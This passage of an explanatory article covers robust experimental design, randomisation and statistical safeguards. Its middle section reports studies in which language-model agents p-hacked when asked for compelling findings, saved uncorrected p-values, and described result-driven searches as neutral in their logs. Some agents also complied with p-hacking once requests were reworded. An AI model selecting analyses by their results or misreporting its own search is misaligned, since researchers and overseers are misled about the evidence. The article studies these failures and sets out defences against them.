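Generalised Bayesian design, the method Barlas and colleagues propose, doesn't require a specific alternative model. Ordinary Bayesian updating multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability it gives to the data. The generalised version multiplies by exp(−ω × loss) instead, where the loss measures how badly the hypothesis fits the data and the learning rate ω sets how much the agent learns from each reading. With one choice of loss and ω equal to 1, this is the same as ordinary updating. Another choice of loss gives less weight to readings far from what the agent expected, which limits the influence of a single extreme value.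 The agent also uses the same loss in the score by which it chooses the next experiment.

A lower learning rate slows a mistake but doesn't correct it. With the ordinary loss and ω at 0.5, five readings from the detector stuck on positive would raise the odds in favour of hypothesis A to 243 to 1 instead of 59,049 to 1, and further readings would keep raising them.

Barlas and colleagues tested the method on four simulated problems, each with a correct model, with outliers and with the wrong noise distribution.

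| Problem | Experiments per run | Learning rate | Result compared with standard Bayesian design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting a line, with a poor prior | 10 | 1 | Mostly similar, with the best version often ahead |
| Drug concentration over time | 5 | 0.2 | Worse with a correct model, often better with a wrong one |
| A person's preferences between baskets of goods | 10 | 0.6 | Low error in all three cases |
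| Finding two hidden objects | 30 | 0.4 | Similar with a correct model, better with outliers |

The gains were clearest with outliers. In the search for hidden objects, the standard method also performed well when the noise assumption was wrong, because the assumed noise was not far from the true noise.

The main drawback is that the experimenter has to choose the learning rate before there are any data. Barlas and colleagues set it separately for each problem with the likely faults in mind. For the drug problem, they chose a low rate because half of the readings could be outliers, which an agent in a new laboratory would not know. A badly matched rate can do harm, and on the same problem, one version of the method got worse as it collected more data. The tests also covered only outliers and wrong assumptions about noise. In the line-fitting problem, most of the methods measured at the extremes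 of the range, where they would miss a curve through the middle.

### Planning for the worst case within a budget

Abdulsamad and colleagues treat design as a game between the experimenter and an opponent called "nature". The experimenter first chooses how to select experiments. Nature then chooses the process that produces the data so as to make the experiments as uninformative as possible, but the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between that process and the experimenter's model must stay within a set limit. Without this limit, nature could make the results independent of the unknown quantity, and no experiment would provide any information about it.

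The solution has one setting, α, between 0 and 1. A larger budget means a lower α. The experimenter should raise the probability of the data to the power α when updating, which has the same effect as a learning rate below 1, and should choose the experiment with the best worst-case score. For α close to 1, that score is approximately

expected information gain − ((1 − α)/2) × variance of the information gain

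Suppose one experiment has an expected gain of 1.1 units with a variance of 2, and another has an expected gain of 1.0 with a variance of 0.2. With α at 0.8, they score 0.90 and 0.98, so the lower-variance experiment ranks first.

In simulations, the method reduced the error of the final estimates. When fitting a straight line to data whose noise produced more extreme values than the model assumed, its lowest error was 0.247, compared with 0.257 for standard design. When comparing two success rates that varied more than the model allowed, its lowest error was 0.071, compared with 0.106. Cautious updating accounts for about half of this second improvement, since it lowered the error from 0.109 to 0.090 even when the designs were random.

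The robust design behind the 0.071 figure assigned all 100 participants to the second of two treatments, while the standard design assigned 41 to the first and 59 to the second. For the first treatment, the robust design relied on the prior, which was sound because the simulation drew the true success rates from it. An experimenter with a mistaken prior about that treatment would have had no data to correct it.

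The method does not solve the chemist's problem either. For a line with normally distributed noise, the robust score for the slope is ½ log(1 + α*ncτ*²/σ²), where τ is the standard deviation of the prior for the slope and *c* is again the average of *x*². The score increases with *c* whatever α is, so the two ends still score highest.

Abdulsamad and colleagues acknowledge that planning for the worst case can be too conservative, and that nobody yet knows how to adjust α as data come in. They also plan only one experiment at a time. Their finding about simulation noise applies more widely. Computers usually have to estimate these scores by simulation, and an optimiser that treats noisy estimates as exact can choose a poor design. In a line-fitting problem with ten design variables, direct optimisation fell short of the best possible score by 0.33 on average. Spreading the choice over many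 designs, with more weight on those that scored well, cut the shortfall to 0.08.

### The dispute over randomisation

Huan and colleagues suggest hedging against a wrong model by putting some randomness back into the design, or by spreading experiments across the range of possible settings. Neither approach requires a list of alternative models. But a random choice will often be worse than the best choice under the agent's model, and statisticians and economists disagree about whether an experimenter with a clear model should ever choose at random.

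In *Why Experimenters Might Not Always Want to Randomize* (2016), the economist Maximilian Kasy considers how to assign people to a treatment or a comparison group. His example has four people, whose values on a measurement taken beforehand are 0, 1, 2 and 3. The table shows the mean squared error of the estimated treatment effect when the experimenter chooses at random among the permitted assignments.

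| Permitted assignments | Error if the outcome rises with *x* | Error if the outcome falls with *x*² |
|---|---|---|
| Any with at least one person in each group | 3.2 | 20.6 |
| Two people in each group | 2.7 | 17.3 |
| One from each pair of neighbours (0 and 1, 2 and 3) | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| Only 0 and 3 against 1 and 2 | 1.0 | 5.0 |

Each restriction reduces the error. More generally, Kasy argues that the expected error of a randomly chosen assignment is the average of the expected errors of all the assignments that might be picked, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them. An experimenter who can calculate the expected error of each assignment should therefore use the one with the lowest. If nothing distinguishes the people beforehand, all assignments with equal-sized groups are equally good, and choosing among them at random doesn't increase the expected error.

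Kasy accepts that the ranking depends on the experimenter's prior, and that tests which compare the result with other random assignments are valid only if the experimenter did randomise. As a compromise, he suggests choosing at random among assignments that are close to the best. A simple way to find a good assignment is to draw 500 at random and score them. The best of them has a 99% chance of being in the top 1% of all possible assignments. A World Bank blog post asked whether this and a similar proposal amounted to rerandomisation, the established practice of redrawing an assignment that looks unbalanced.

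Abhijit Banerjee, Sylvain Chassang and Erik Snowberg agree in *Decision-Theoretic Approaches to Experiment Design and External Validity* that an experimenter who has to satisfy only herself need not randomise. But they reply that most experimenters also have to convince people with different priors, and that random assignment protects against those critics.

Suppose an agent fills 24 vials in a row and gives the additive to every second one. A critic suspects that the pipette has two tips and that one delivers too much, making alternate vials read 5 points too high and the rest 5 points too low. That would throw the comparison off by 10 points, and the agent can't rule it out unless it recorded which tip filled which vial. If the agent had picked the 12 vials at random, an error that large would require the draw to match the tips exactly. There are about 2.7 million ways to pick 12 vials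 from 24, and the typical error over all of them is only about 2 points.

Kasy's proof also covers the worst case, but the result depends on his definition, which finds the worst pattern of errors separately for each assignment and then averages. For any split of the 24 vials, some pattern of 5-point errors would produce a squared error of 100, so randomising gains nothing by his measure. If the pattern is instead fixed before the draw, the worst average squared error under random assignment is about 4. Abdulsamad and colleagues also fix the pattern first, since their opponent knows how the experimenter will choose but not which assignment she will draw. This definition suits a laboratory better, because a faulty pipette's errors do not depend on the assignment.

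Kasy's argument gives an automated experimenter a reason not to rely on coin flips alone, since the software already records each vial's position, reagent batch and age, and can score thousands of assignments in seconds. But the reply from Banerjee and colleagues is a reason not to always run the best-scoring assignment. The agent's prior may be buried in code or a language model, where critics can't examine it, and the agent may apply the same rule hundreds of times. If it alternates vials on 100 plates, the 10-point error from the pipette remains in the average, whereas drawing a new random assignment for each plate reduces the typical error of the average to about 0.2 points. Choosing at random among well-balanced assignments keeps most of the benefits of both balance and randomization.

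The same compromise works for choosing which conditions to test. Suppose an agent studying the chemist's temperatures has 240 vials. It tests 216 at the two extreme temperatures, the best choice under its straight-line model, and the other 24 at random temperatures in between. This raises the variance of the slope estimate by 7%, but the curve that peaks at 50% would show up at nearly seven standard errors, even if the agent had not suspected a curve beforehand.

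## Do AI agents p-hack?

A well-designed experiment can still produce a false discovery if someone decides how to analyse it after seeing the results. P-hacking means trying several analyses, or choosing among them by their results, so that the reported p-value overstates the evidence. Language-model agents often p-hack when a user asks for a compelling finding. None of the main studies measured how often they p-hack when the request is neutral.

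### How a search produces false discoveries

Suppose the chemist's additive does nothing, and she tests its effect on 20 unrelated properties of the product. Each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, meaning a p-value below 0.05. The chance of no false positives in 20 tests is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so she has a 64% chance of at least one. With 100 tests, the chance is over 99%. Even a p-value below 0.01 is weaker evidence than it looks, since the smallest of 20 will be that low in 18% of such experiments.

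These figures assume that the tests are independent. If the properties rise and fall together, the 20 tests act more like a few independent tests, so a false discovery is less likely.

The chemist can also search for a significant result by testing repeatedly as her data come in. If she tests after each of five equal batches and stops as soon as the p-value drops below 0.05, her false-positive rate is 14%.

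She can cause the same distortion without meaning to, even with only one test. Suppose she tries the useless additive in two solvents, plots the yields, and tests only the solvent where the gap looks larger. She can truthfully report running one test, but she would have tested the other solvent if its gap had been larger. Her false-positive rate is therefore almost 10%, the same as if she had run both tests and reported the better one. Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken named this problem the "garden of forking paths". A p-value is calculated as if the analysis had been fixed in advance, so it doesn't account for the other analyses she would have chosen if the data had been different.

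P-hacking is different from using the wrong test, because a p-hacked result can come from an analysis that any reviewer would approve. In an example from *Fisher-R1* (2026), GPT-5.4 noticed outliers in a dataset, fitted an ordinary linear regression anyway and made a false discovery. An agent with better statistical judgement would have avoided that mistake. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) separates failures of ability like this one from cases in which something other than the evidence shapes the conclusion.

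### Agents make searching cheap

Researchers p-hacked long before AI agents existed, but each extra analysis took them time. Agents make extra analyses fast and almost free. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) had each agent fit 100 statistical models to a dataset. A run took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68, or less than two cents a model. In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, Gao and Xiao (2026) paid a median of $3.17 for a complete research report with code, which typically took an agent 53 minutes. Their experiment copied one in which 164 human teams had spent an estimated 27 person-years.

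Many researchers already delegate analysis to AI agents. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) cites a survey from February and March 2026 in which 20% of quantitative social scientists, and 39% of economists, regularly used coding agents (agents that write and run programs).

The search is also easy to hide. A final report usually presents one main analysis, and a reader can't tell whether the agent ran one model or 300 before choosing it. Miao and colleagues point out that agents can also make the search easier to audit, because software can log every model they fit, but this helps only if someone keeps the logs and reads them. Some companies have started doing so. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes a team that uses agents in experiments comparing versions of a product. The team now audits finished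 sessions for searches across metrics or time periods, data exclusions added afterwards, and experiments extended after someone saw the results.

### Asking for a compelling finding when there is none

Gunsilius and colleagues measured p-hacking on simulated data from 100 randomised trials of an imaginary employment programme. Each trial had 2,000 participants, half of them in the programme. The data covered nine outcomes, such as employment, earnings, debt and psychological distress, after 6 and 12 months. The programme had no effect on any of them, so any discovery had to be false.

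The prompt said the team needed "one compelling, defensible finding" to motivate its next study. It invited the agent to compare outcomes, follow-up times and groups of participants, and told it to explain its choice and discuss how exploratory the finding was. The instructions fixed the type of regression but let the agent choose the outcome, the participants and the control variables.

| Agent | Reports leading with a p-value of 0.05 or less | Tests the agent said it ran (median) | Significant reports that opened with no concrete reason for doubt |
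|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 97 of 99 (98%) | 90 | 85% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88 of 100 (88%) | 312 | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74 of 100 (74%) | 342 | 31% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 of 97 (54%) | 378 | 35% |

Nine outcomes at two follow-up times allow 18 tests before the agent looks at any subgroup. If the tests were independent, they would give at least one false discovery 60% of the time. With hundreds of tests, an agent that reported its smallest p-value would almost always report one below 0.05. Claude Opus 5.5 led with a significant result only about half the time, so if it searched as widely in its other runs, it must often have seen a significant result and led with something else.

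The individual tests were sound, so the false discoveries came from the choice of analysis. In a companion simulation, Gunsilius and colleagues took the programs GPT-6-Luna had written for its chosen analyses and ran them on new data with no effects. The programs rejected the null hypothesis 4.1% to 5.9% of the time, close to the expected 5%.

The headline rates do not distinguish an agent that hides its search from one that admits to it. For the last column of the table, a model read the opening of each report, with the statistics masked, and looked for a concrete reason to doubt the finding. Calling the finding exploratory was not enough. More than half of the significant reports from each Claude model opened by saying that the finding failed, for example because it did not survive a correction for the number of tests. If only significant reports without a concrete warning at the start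 count as misleading, the rates are roughly 83% for GPT-6-Luna, 62% for GPT-6.1-Sol, 23% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 19% for Claude Opus 5.5.

Those warnings would protect a careful reader, but software that collected only the agents' saved p-values would miss them. The agents saved a p-value for their chosen finding in a separate file, and it was never the corrected one.

Simulated data might encourage unusual behaviour, so the team repeated the test with GPT-6-Luna on data from three published experiments on a workplace wellness programme, financial information for working mothers, and ethical shopping. They reshuffled who received the treatment in two experiments and added an invented treatment to the third, so there was no effect to find. The agent reported a significant result in 99 of 102 datasets.

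In a further simulation, the programme raised employment after 12 months by 6.2 percentage points, an effect that a test chosen in advance detected 79% of the time. GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result in all 99 usable datasets, but in 12 of them it chose an outcome that the programme had not affected. It also reported significance 98% of the time when the programme had no effect, so a significant result from it is almost no evidence that the programme works. It multiplies the odds by only about 1.02, compared with about 16 for a significant result from the test chosen in advance.

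### Two re-analyses of published data

With real data, nobody can simply count the false discoveries. Gunsilius and colleagues instead looked for signs that the results had influenced the agent's choice. They reran the agent on many random subsets of the data and recorded whether it chose the same analysis as in its original run. An agent that ignores the results should choose that analysis equally often whether its p-value is large or small. The ratio in the table below divides the rate at which the agent chose the analysis when it looked at least as favourable as in the original run by the overall rate. A ratio of 1 means no sign of selection. (The team also uses the ratio to correct the reported p-value.)

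The data in the table came from a 1994 study by the economists David Card and Alan Krueger. They compared employment at 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and neighbouring Pennsylvania before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage. The prompt asked for the "most statistically compelling finding" among analyses the agent could justify.

| Agent | Chose the same analysis when it looked favourable | Chose it otherwise | Ratio |
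|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 12.6% | 7.2% | 1.72 |
| GPT-6.1-Terra | 23.4% | 12.7% | 1.79 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 18.1% | 8.9% | 1.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 90.2% | 90.4% | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, disguised data | 77.7% | 77.2% | 1.01 |

In its original run, GPT-6-Luna found that the higher minimum wage added about 3.0 employees per restaurant, with a p-value of 0.025. Card and Krueger's similar regression had estimated a gain of 2.3, with a p-value of 0.055. The agent left managers out of its count, used a different standard error and kept more restaurants. An economist could defend each choice. Two other models reviewed the analyses from the reruns and judged 99.5% of them sound. Yet the agents chose each measure of employment at least twice as often when it gave the most significant result as when it didn't.

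By contrast, Claude Sonnet 5.5 declined to lead with the most statistically compelling result in 97% of its reruns. In its original run, it explained that picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks at the data would overstate the evidence. It had still taken those looks, but it did not use them to decide what to report.

The model may have recognised a famous dataset and repeated the standard analysis, since it named Card and Krueger in 19% of its sessions. Disguising the names, dates and scales made almost no difference to the ratio, which counts against this explanation, although the model still named the study in 11% of the disguised sessions.

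The same model led with a significant result in 74 of the 100 simulated trials, so its restraint depends on the task. The wording may have contributed to the difference, because a request for the most statistically compelling result sounds more like p-hacking than a request for a compelling and defensible finding, which sounds like ordinary research. The minimum-wage question also has a more obvious standard analysis than a trial with nine outcomes and no stated hypothesis.

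The other re-analysis used survey answers from 154,921 people in 46 countries. The request came from an imaginary researcher working with groups that favour more open immigration. She wanted to know whether immigration erodes support for the welfare state, and asked GPT-6-Luna to lead with the most compelling finding. The agent fitted the same regression to six questions about the government's responsibilities, and all six estimates were negative. It chose the question about supporting the unemployed because, in its words, "it has the clearest negative estimate", and reported a p-value of 0.012.

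The reruns, each on 16 of the 46 countries, indicate that the result influenced the agent's choice of analysis, although the agent described its search in the log as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision". It chose the same analysis in 79 of 500 reruns where that analysis looked as favourable as in the original, and in 32 of 500 where it did not, for a ratio of 2.42. An agent's own account of why it chose an analysis is therefore not enough to rule out p-hacking.

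The agent selected for statistical significance rather than to suit the researcher's politics, since its finding supported the opposing side. On the full data, 13 of 20 runs for the pro-immigration researcher led with this analysis, as did 11 of 20 runs for an anti-immigration researcher.

### The wording of the request

Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026), in *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?*, tested how the wording of a request affects whether coding agents p-hack. They ran 640 sessions in which Claude Code and Codex reanalysed the data from four papers with null results. Ordinary requests, including ones that hinted at a preferred direction, shifted the estimates only modestly. The agents also refused some requests to p-hack. But when the team reworded the request to make p-hacking sound legitimate, the agents complied and produced inflated estimates.

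The refusals thus depended on how the request was worded, even when it called for the same analysis. A user can word a request in a way that avoids a refusal without trying to deceive anyone. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* quotes a user who asked an agent to look for valid reasons to justify removing a date from the data. There may be good reasons to remove a date, but an agent that looks for them only when the date is inconvenient will bias the result.

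Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, asked whether a reviewer can catch this kind of steering. Four language models from 2025 analysed three datasets, about red cards in football, AI assistance for programmers, and television news. The researchers fixed the quantity that each agent had to estimate and varied only the framing of the prompt. A neutral prompt was the baseline. One prompt called the hypothesis plausible, another called it implausible, and two more told the agent to look for supporting analyses. One of those last two explicitly encouraged p-hacking.

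Claude Sonnet 4.5 audited the full transcripts of all 4,946 runs and passed 67% of them. It caught much of the misconduct, rejecting 23% of runs with the neutral prompt and 57% of those with the strongest encouragement to p-hack. Depending on the dataset, the share of runs supporting the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the strongest encouragement than with the sceptical prompt. Removing the rejected runs narrowed these gaps but didn't eliminate them. Merely calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made a modest difference, in line with what Asher and colleagues found.

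An agent can also change its conclusion while its numbers stay nearly the same. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) prompted two agents to choose the defensible approach whose result was closest to a hypothesis. The share of significantly negative estimates rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for one agent and from 23.4% to 24.7% for the other, differences small enough to be due to chance. Yet one agent reversed its verdict on the hypothesis, which a check of p-values alone would have missed.

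### Personas and the immigration question

Miao and colleagues tested whether AI agents p-hack without being encouraged to. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a persona, which was a short paragraph stating a belief about the research question, and told it to analyse the data rigorously. None of the personas mentioned p-hacking or asked for a particular result. The four questions concerned the effects of immigration on support for the welfare state, of coffee on health, of social media on teenagers' mental health, and of gut bacteria on body weight. Twenty agents with each persona worked on each question.

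On all four questions, the reported effects moved towards the persona's belief. On the immigration question, the agents could be compared with 42 human teams with known views who had analysed the same survey. The average estimates from pro-immigration and anti-immigration teams differed by 2.8 percentage points of welfare support for each percentage point of immigration. The agents' estimates differed by 2.0 points, or 72% of the human gap.

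The team then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years to break any real link with welfare support. Agents with opposing personas still differed by 0.8 points, so disagreement about a real pattern in the data can't account for the whole gap.

Logs of the runs show how the gap arose. Each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 to report. In the first round, agents with the two personas got almost the same results. When an early model gave a negative estimate, an agent with the anti-immigration persona took it as evidence, while one with the pro-immigration persona suspected a distortion and proposed adjusting for differences between countries. Pro-immigration agents also relied more on data on the flow of new immigrants, which tended to give positive estimates, and less on data on the total immigrant population, which tended to give negative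 ones. The gap widened with each round, and again when the agents chose which model to report.

An AI reviewer passed 137 of these 160 analyses. The team also gave 40 of them to people with doctoral-level training in statistics, and a majority of these reviewers passed 31. For each one, reviewers saw a summary of the analysis the agent chose but not the 99 it left out.

Personas had a larger effect in this experiment than the plausibility of the hypothesis had in Bertran and colleagues' study, perhaps because every agent had to fit 100 models and could see its earlier results while choosing the next ones. This gave an agent's belief many chances to influence the analysis. The 100-model requirement also makes the experiment a poor guide to how many models an agent would try on its own.

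The effect, found in July 2026, had disappeared in newer models by November. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration experiment with the same prompts and a corrected data file. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents found a significant result in the direction of their persona, close to the original results. No agents using Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6-Luna did.

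At least one of the newer models still p-hacks. The beliefs stated in GPT-6-Luna's personas did not affect its results, but when asked for a compelling finding, it reported significance in 97 of 99 trials with no effects.

### People disagree too

Some of the variation between agents would also exist if people did the analysis. The football data used by Bertran and colleagues come from a 2018 study in which 29 human teams tested whether referees give more red cards to players with darker skin, and 20 of the teams found significant evidence that they do. People also seem to select among their results. Miao and colleagues used an "agentic bootstrap", which compares a reported result with those of thousands of agent-run analyses, and found that 13.5% of the human teams' immigration results were in the most extreme 5% of the agents' distribution.

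The 54% to 98% rates have no human benchmark, because nobody has given human analysts the same simulated employment trials with the same request. A junior researcher whose manager asked for one compelling finding might well search through subgroups too, though she would probably not finish 300 tests in an afternoon.

### The rate for a neutral request

The request in those trials called for a finding, suggested where to look and gave no explicit option to report that there was nothing to find. The results are good evidence of what agents do under that kind of pressure, which is common in research and business, but they do not show how often agents p-hack in general.

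None of these studies reports how often an agent makes a false discovery when asked a neutral question about data known to contain no effect. Gunsilius and colleagues published no neutral prompt for the employment task. Bertran and colleagues used a neutral prompt, but on real data, where nobody knows the right answer. Miao and colleagues used a neutral persona to map the range of possible analyses of the real immigration data, but on shuffled data they compared opposing personas.

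An agent that chose its analysis without regard to the results would have a rate of about 5%. Asher and colleagues saw modest shifts under ordinary requests, which suggests that the neutral rate is well below 54%, at least when the agent has a specific published analysis to follow. But a published null result does not prove there is no effect, and the agents they tested date from early 2026.

Even neutral requests can produce different answers. Gao and Xiao gave 150 Claude agents identical instructions and ten years of trading data for a large US stock fund. All 150 found that the gap between buying and selling prices had narrowed. Gao and Xiao also asked whether trading volume had changed, without specifying whether to measure it in dollars or shares. Ninety agents used dollars and found growth of about 6% a year, while the other 60 used shares and found a decline of nearly 5%.

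This leaves the user free to p-hack even if the agents don't. Suppose a user runs ten agents to look for an effect that doesn't exist, and each has a 5% chance of reporting one. If the runs were independent, there would be a 40% chance that at least one agent reports an effect. All ten runs would cost about $32 at Gao and Xiao's median price. Runs on the same data are not independent, so the true chance would be lower, but the user could still keep the one significant report and delete the other nine.

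## Can a result be trusted after an agent has searched for it?

A result can be true even if an agent tried hundreds of analyses to find it. But an ordinary p-value doesn't account for the search, so a reader can't tell how strong the evidence is. Statisticians have several ways to restore a statistical guarantee, which differ mainly in how much of the data the agent may look at before choosing an analysis. More freedom usually requires more data, more computing or stronger assumptions.

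### Fixing the analysis in advance

The strictest method is to write down the outcome, sample, statistical model and threshold before anyone sees the data, so that the agent only carries out the plan. A valid test with a 5% threshold can then use all of the data, and it will make a false discovery in at most 5% of experiments where there is no effect.

A researcher who cares about several outcomes can instead fix a list of tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 20 outcomes, each needs a p-value below 0.0025, and the chance of any false discovery is at most 5%, whether or not the outcomes are related.

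Agents often apply corrections like this without being asked, but they count only the tests they ran. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that the list has to include every analysis the agent would have reported on any dataset. When GPT-6.1-Sol reanalysed the minimum-wage data, it counted 26 tests, and its correction raised the p-value from 0.027 to 0.70, so the finding was no longer statistically significant. When it was rerun on random subsets of the same data, its count ranged from 6 to 194. The reruns produced 129 different analyses, so the original list of 26 was too short to support a guarantee. A Bonferroni correction for only 38 analyses would raise the p-value to 1.

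A fixed plan also prevents the agent from following up anything unexpected, which is much of the reason for using one.

### Testing on data the agent has not seen

A researcher can let the agent explore freely if she hides part of the data. The agent searches the visible part and commits to one analysis. A program then runs that analysis once on the hidden part. Because the agent never saw the hidden data, it can't have fitted its analysis to chance patterns there, so the p-value is valid however long the search was.

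Testing a result on hidden data requires that the hidden data be independent of the data the agent searched, and that the agent have no information about them. A language model may have such information before the search starts if its training text included a paper about the same data.

The main drawback of holding back data for a final test is lower statistical power. If the chemist holds back half of her 50 vials, her chance of detecting an 8-point effect falls from about 80% to about 50%.

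The hidden data also lose their value with use. Suppose an agent wants to predict yield from 20 properties of the starting materials, none of which has any effect. It tests each property on the hidden data. It then combines all 20 into one score, adding the properties that went with higher yields and subtracting those that went with lower yields, and tests the score on the same data. The chance associations now add up instead of cancelling out. If the properties are independent, the score's association with yield will typically be about 3.6 standard errors from zero, for a p-value of 0.0004, yet the score would predict nothing on new data. Even with a Bonferroni correction for all 21 tests, the useless score would still pass about 80% of the time.

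*Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (Sargsyan, 2025) avoids the problem by giving each hypothesis its own portion of hidden data, assigned before testing begins. With 20 hypotheses, each gets a twentieth of the data. A reusable holdout instead adds random noise to each answer so that the agent learns less about the particular data. This allows more tests but makes each answer less accurate. In a laboratory, the agent can make new measurements instead of dividing up old ones.

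Asking an agent not to open the hidden file is weak protection, so Sargsyan built an environment in which the file does not exist while the agent's code is running. In a test, the code could not read the hidden data even when it had the exact path. However, the environment can't hide a public dataset. The paper's example uses wine measurements that come with a popular Python library, so the agent's code could load them from there. The case studies also did not use this environment, and relied instead on passing only the visible data to the agent's code.

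### A budget for a stream of tests

An agent that tests many hypotheses needs a significance rule that accounts for all of its tests. Suppose it tests 2,000 hypotheses at a threshold of 0.05, and 100 of them are true. With 80% power, it will report about 80 true discoveries and 95 false ones. A Bonferroni correction would prevent nearly all the false discoveries, but each test would need a p-value below 0.000025.

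A more lenient aim is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported discoveries that are false. The standard method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, requires all the p-values before any result can be declared a discovery. An agent that has to decide as it goes can use alpha-investing, which treats the permitted error as a budget. Each test uses up part of the budget, and each discovery adds to it. Discoveries can add to the budget because the limit is on the share of discoveries that are false. A few false discoveries are a small share when the agent has also made 100 real ones, but if it has made no real ones, a single false discovery brings the share to 100%.

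Sargsyan uses a version called LORD. The threshold for test *t* is

*αₜ* = *γₜW*₀ + (*α* − *W*₀) Σ *γ*₍ₜ₋τ₎

*α* is the target false discovery rate and *W*₀ is the starting budget. The sum runs over earlier discoveries, and τ is the number of the test that produced each one. The weights *γ* add up to 1 and shrink as their index grows, so a recent discovery raises the threshold more than an old one.

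The table follows five invented p-values with a target of 0.05 and a starting budget of 0.005.

| Test | p-value | Threshold | Discovery | Budget afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00009 | 0.00027 | Yes | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.04784 | 0.00247 | No | 0.047 |
| 3 | 0.00001 | 0.00057 | Yes | 0.092 |
| 4 | 0.32467 | 0.00290 | No | 0.089 |
| 5 | 0.13846 | 0.00093 | No | 0.088 |

The second hypothesis would have passed an ordinary test at 0.05. If an agent never finds anything, the thresholds soon become very strict. With these settings, its hundredth test would need a p-value below about two in a million.

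LORD keeps the false discovery rate at or below the target at any point chosen in advance. This guarantee requires that each test is valid when its null hypothesis is true, that the p-value of each true null hypothesis is independent of the others, and that each threshold depends only on past results. Testing each hypothesis on its own hidden data makes the p-values independent.

None of this helps if the agent can run a test without recording it in the budget. Sargsyan proposes making that impossible in the software. A single function runs the test, updates the budget and determines whether the result is a discovery. A program that skips the update won't compile, and no other part of the program can compare the p-value with 0.05. The language model writes only the code that looks for improvements. A fixed program around that code loads the hidden data and performs the statistical test.

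In simulations with 2,000 hypotheses, this system had a false discovery rate of about 1%, compared with 41% for a fixed threshold of 0.05. The target was 5%, so the system was probably stricter than necessary and missed some real effects as a result.

The budget covers only the tests that run inside the program. A user could still restart the program several times, each time with a full budget, and report the best campaign.

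### Why e-values can be multiplied

LORD gives each hypothesis one test. An agent might prefer to keep gathering evidence about the same hypothesis until it has enough, but it can't do this with ordinary p-values. For example, two p-values of 0.2 multiply to 0.04, but if the null hypothesis is true, two independent tests will give a product that small 17% of the time.

E-values solve this problem. An e-value is a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains it as the winnings of someone who bets against the null hypothesis in a game that is fair if the null hypothesis is true. Say the gambler starts with $1. If the game is fair, her chance of ending with at least $20 is at most 5%, because a higher chance would put her average above $1. Rejecting the null hypothesis when the e-value reaches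 20 therefore has an error rate of at most 5%. For an error rate of at most *α*, the threshold is 1/*α*.

The gambler can also stake everything she has on another bet. If she has $5 and the next bet is fair, she will still have $5 on average. The product of the e-values therefore also averages at most 1, provided each bet is fair given everything that came before. Since nobody can beat a fair game by choosing when to leave, the agent can check the product after each experiment and stop at any point. The chance that the product ever reaches 20 is at most 5%.

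A simple formula turns a p-value into an e-value:

*e* = 0.5/√*p*

If there is no effect, an exact p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the average of 0.5/√*p* over that range is 1.

Suppose an agent runs three tests of one hypothesis and gets p-values of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.04. The e-values are 5, 2.5 and 2.5. Their product is 12.5 after two tests and 31 after three, so the agent can stop and reject the null hypothesis at an error rate of 5%. If the third p-value had been 0.5, the product would have fallen to 8.8, and the agent could have run a fourth test. The agent must include every test it runs in the product, since leaving out the tests that lowered it would invalidate the 5% error rate.

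This freedom reduces statistical power. A single p-value has to be 0.000625 or lower to reach the threshold of 20. For three independent tests planned in advance, an older method by Ronald Fisher would combine p-values of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.04 into a p-value of 0.001, while an e-value of 31 guarantees only that the error rate is at most about 3%.

### POPPER's attempted falsifications

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes POPPER, which uses e-values to test hypotheses written in ordinary language. It tries to falsify the null hypothesis. If the claim is that a gene regulates an immune signal, the null hypothesis is that the gene does not.

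One language-model agent proposes something that should be true if the null hypothesis is true, for example that the gene's activity is unrelated to the signal across tissues. A relevance checker, also a language model, discards proposals that don't follow from the null hypothesis. Another agent writes and runs the test, and the program converts the p-value to an e-value and multiplies the total by it. POPPER stops when the total reaches the threshold or it runs out of tests.

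For the claim that the gene ZAP70 regulates the immune signal interleukin-2, POPPER first looked for physical interactions between the proteins involved. The p-value was 1, which cut the total to 0.5. A comparison of gene activity across tissues gave 0.0088 and raised the total to 2.67. The third test failed to produce a p-value. The fourth, on rare genetic variants, gave 0.00047 and brought the total to 30.8, well above the threshold of 10 for a 10% error rate. (The three p-values alone would give about 61, so POPPER seems to have counted the failed test as a p-value of 1.)

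The error guarantee rests on three assumptions:

- If the main null hypothesis is true, so is the null hypothesis of every test.
- The agent chooses each test without having seen the data it will use. POPPER shows its design agent only descriptions of the datasets, such as the column names.
- The decision to stop depends only on the evidence so far.

To measure false positives, Huang and colleagues shuffled the columns of the datasets so that there was nothing to find. The target false positive rate was 10%, and they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024.

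| Measure | Six mixed fields | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER's false-positive rate | 10.3% | 8.2% | 8.5% |
| The same without the relevance checker | 13.4% | 34.0% | 30.0% |
| The same with Fisher's method instead of e-values | 31.1% | 26.4% | 17.3% |
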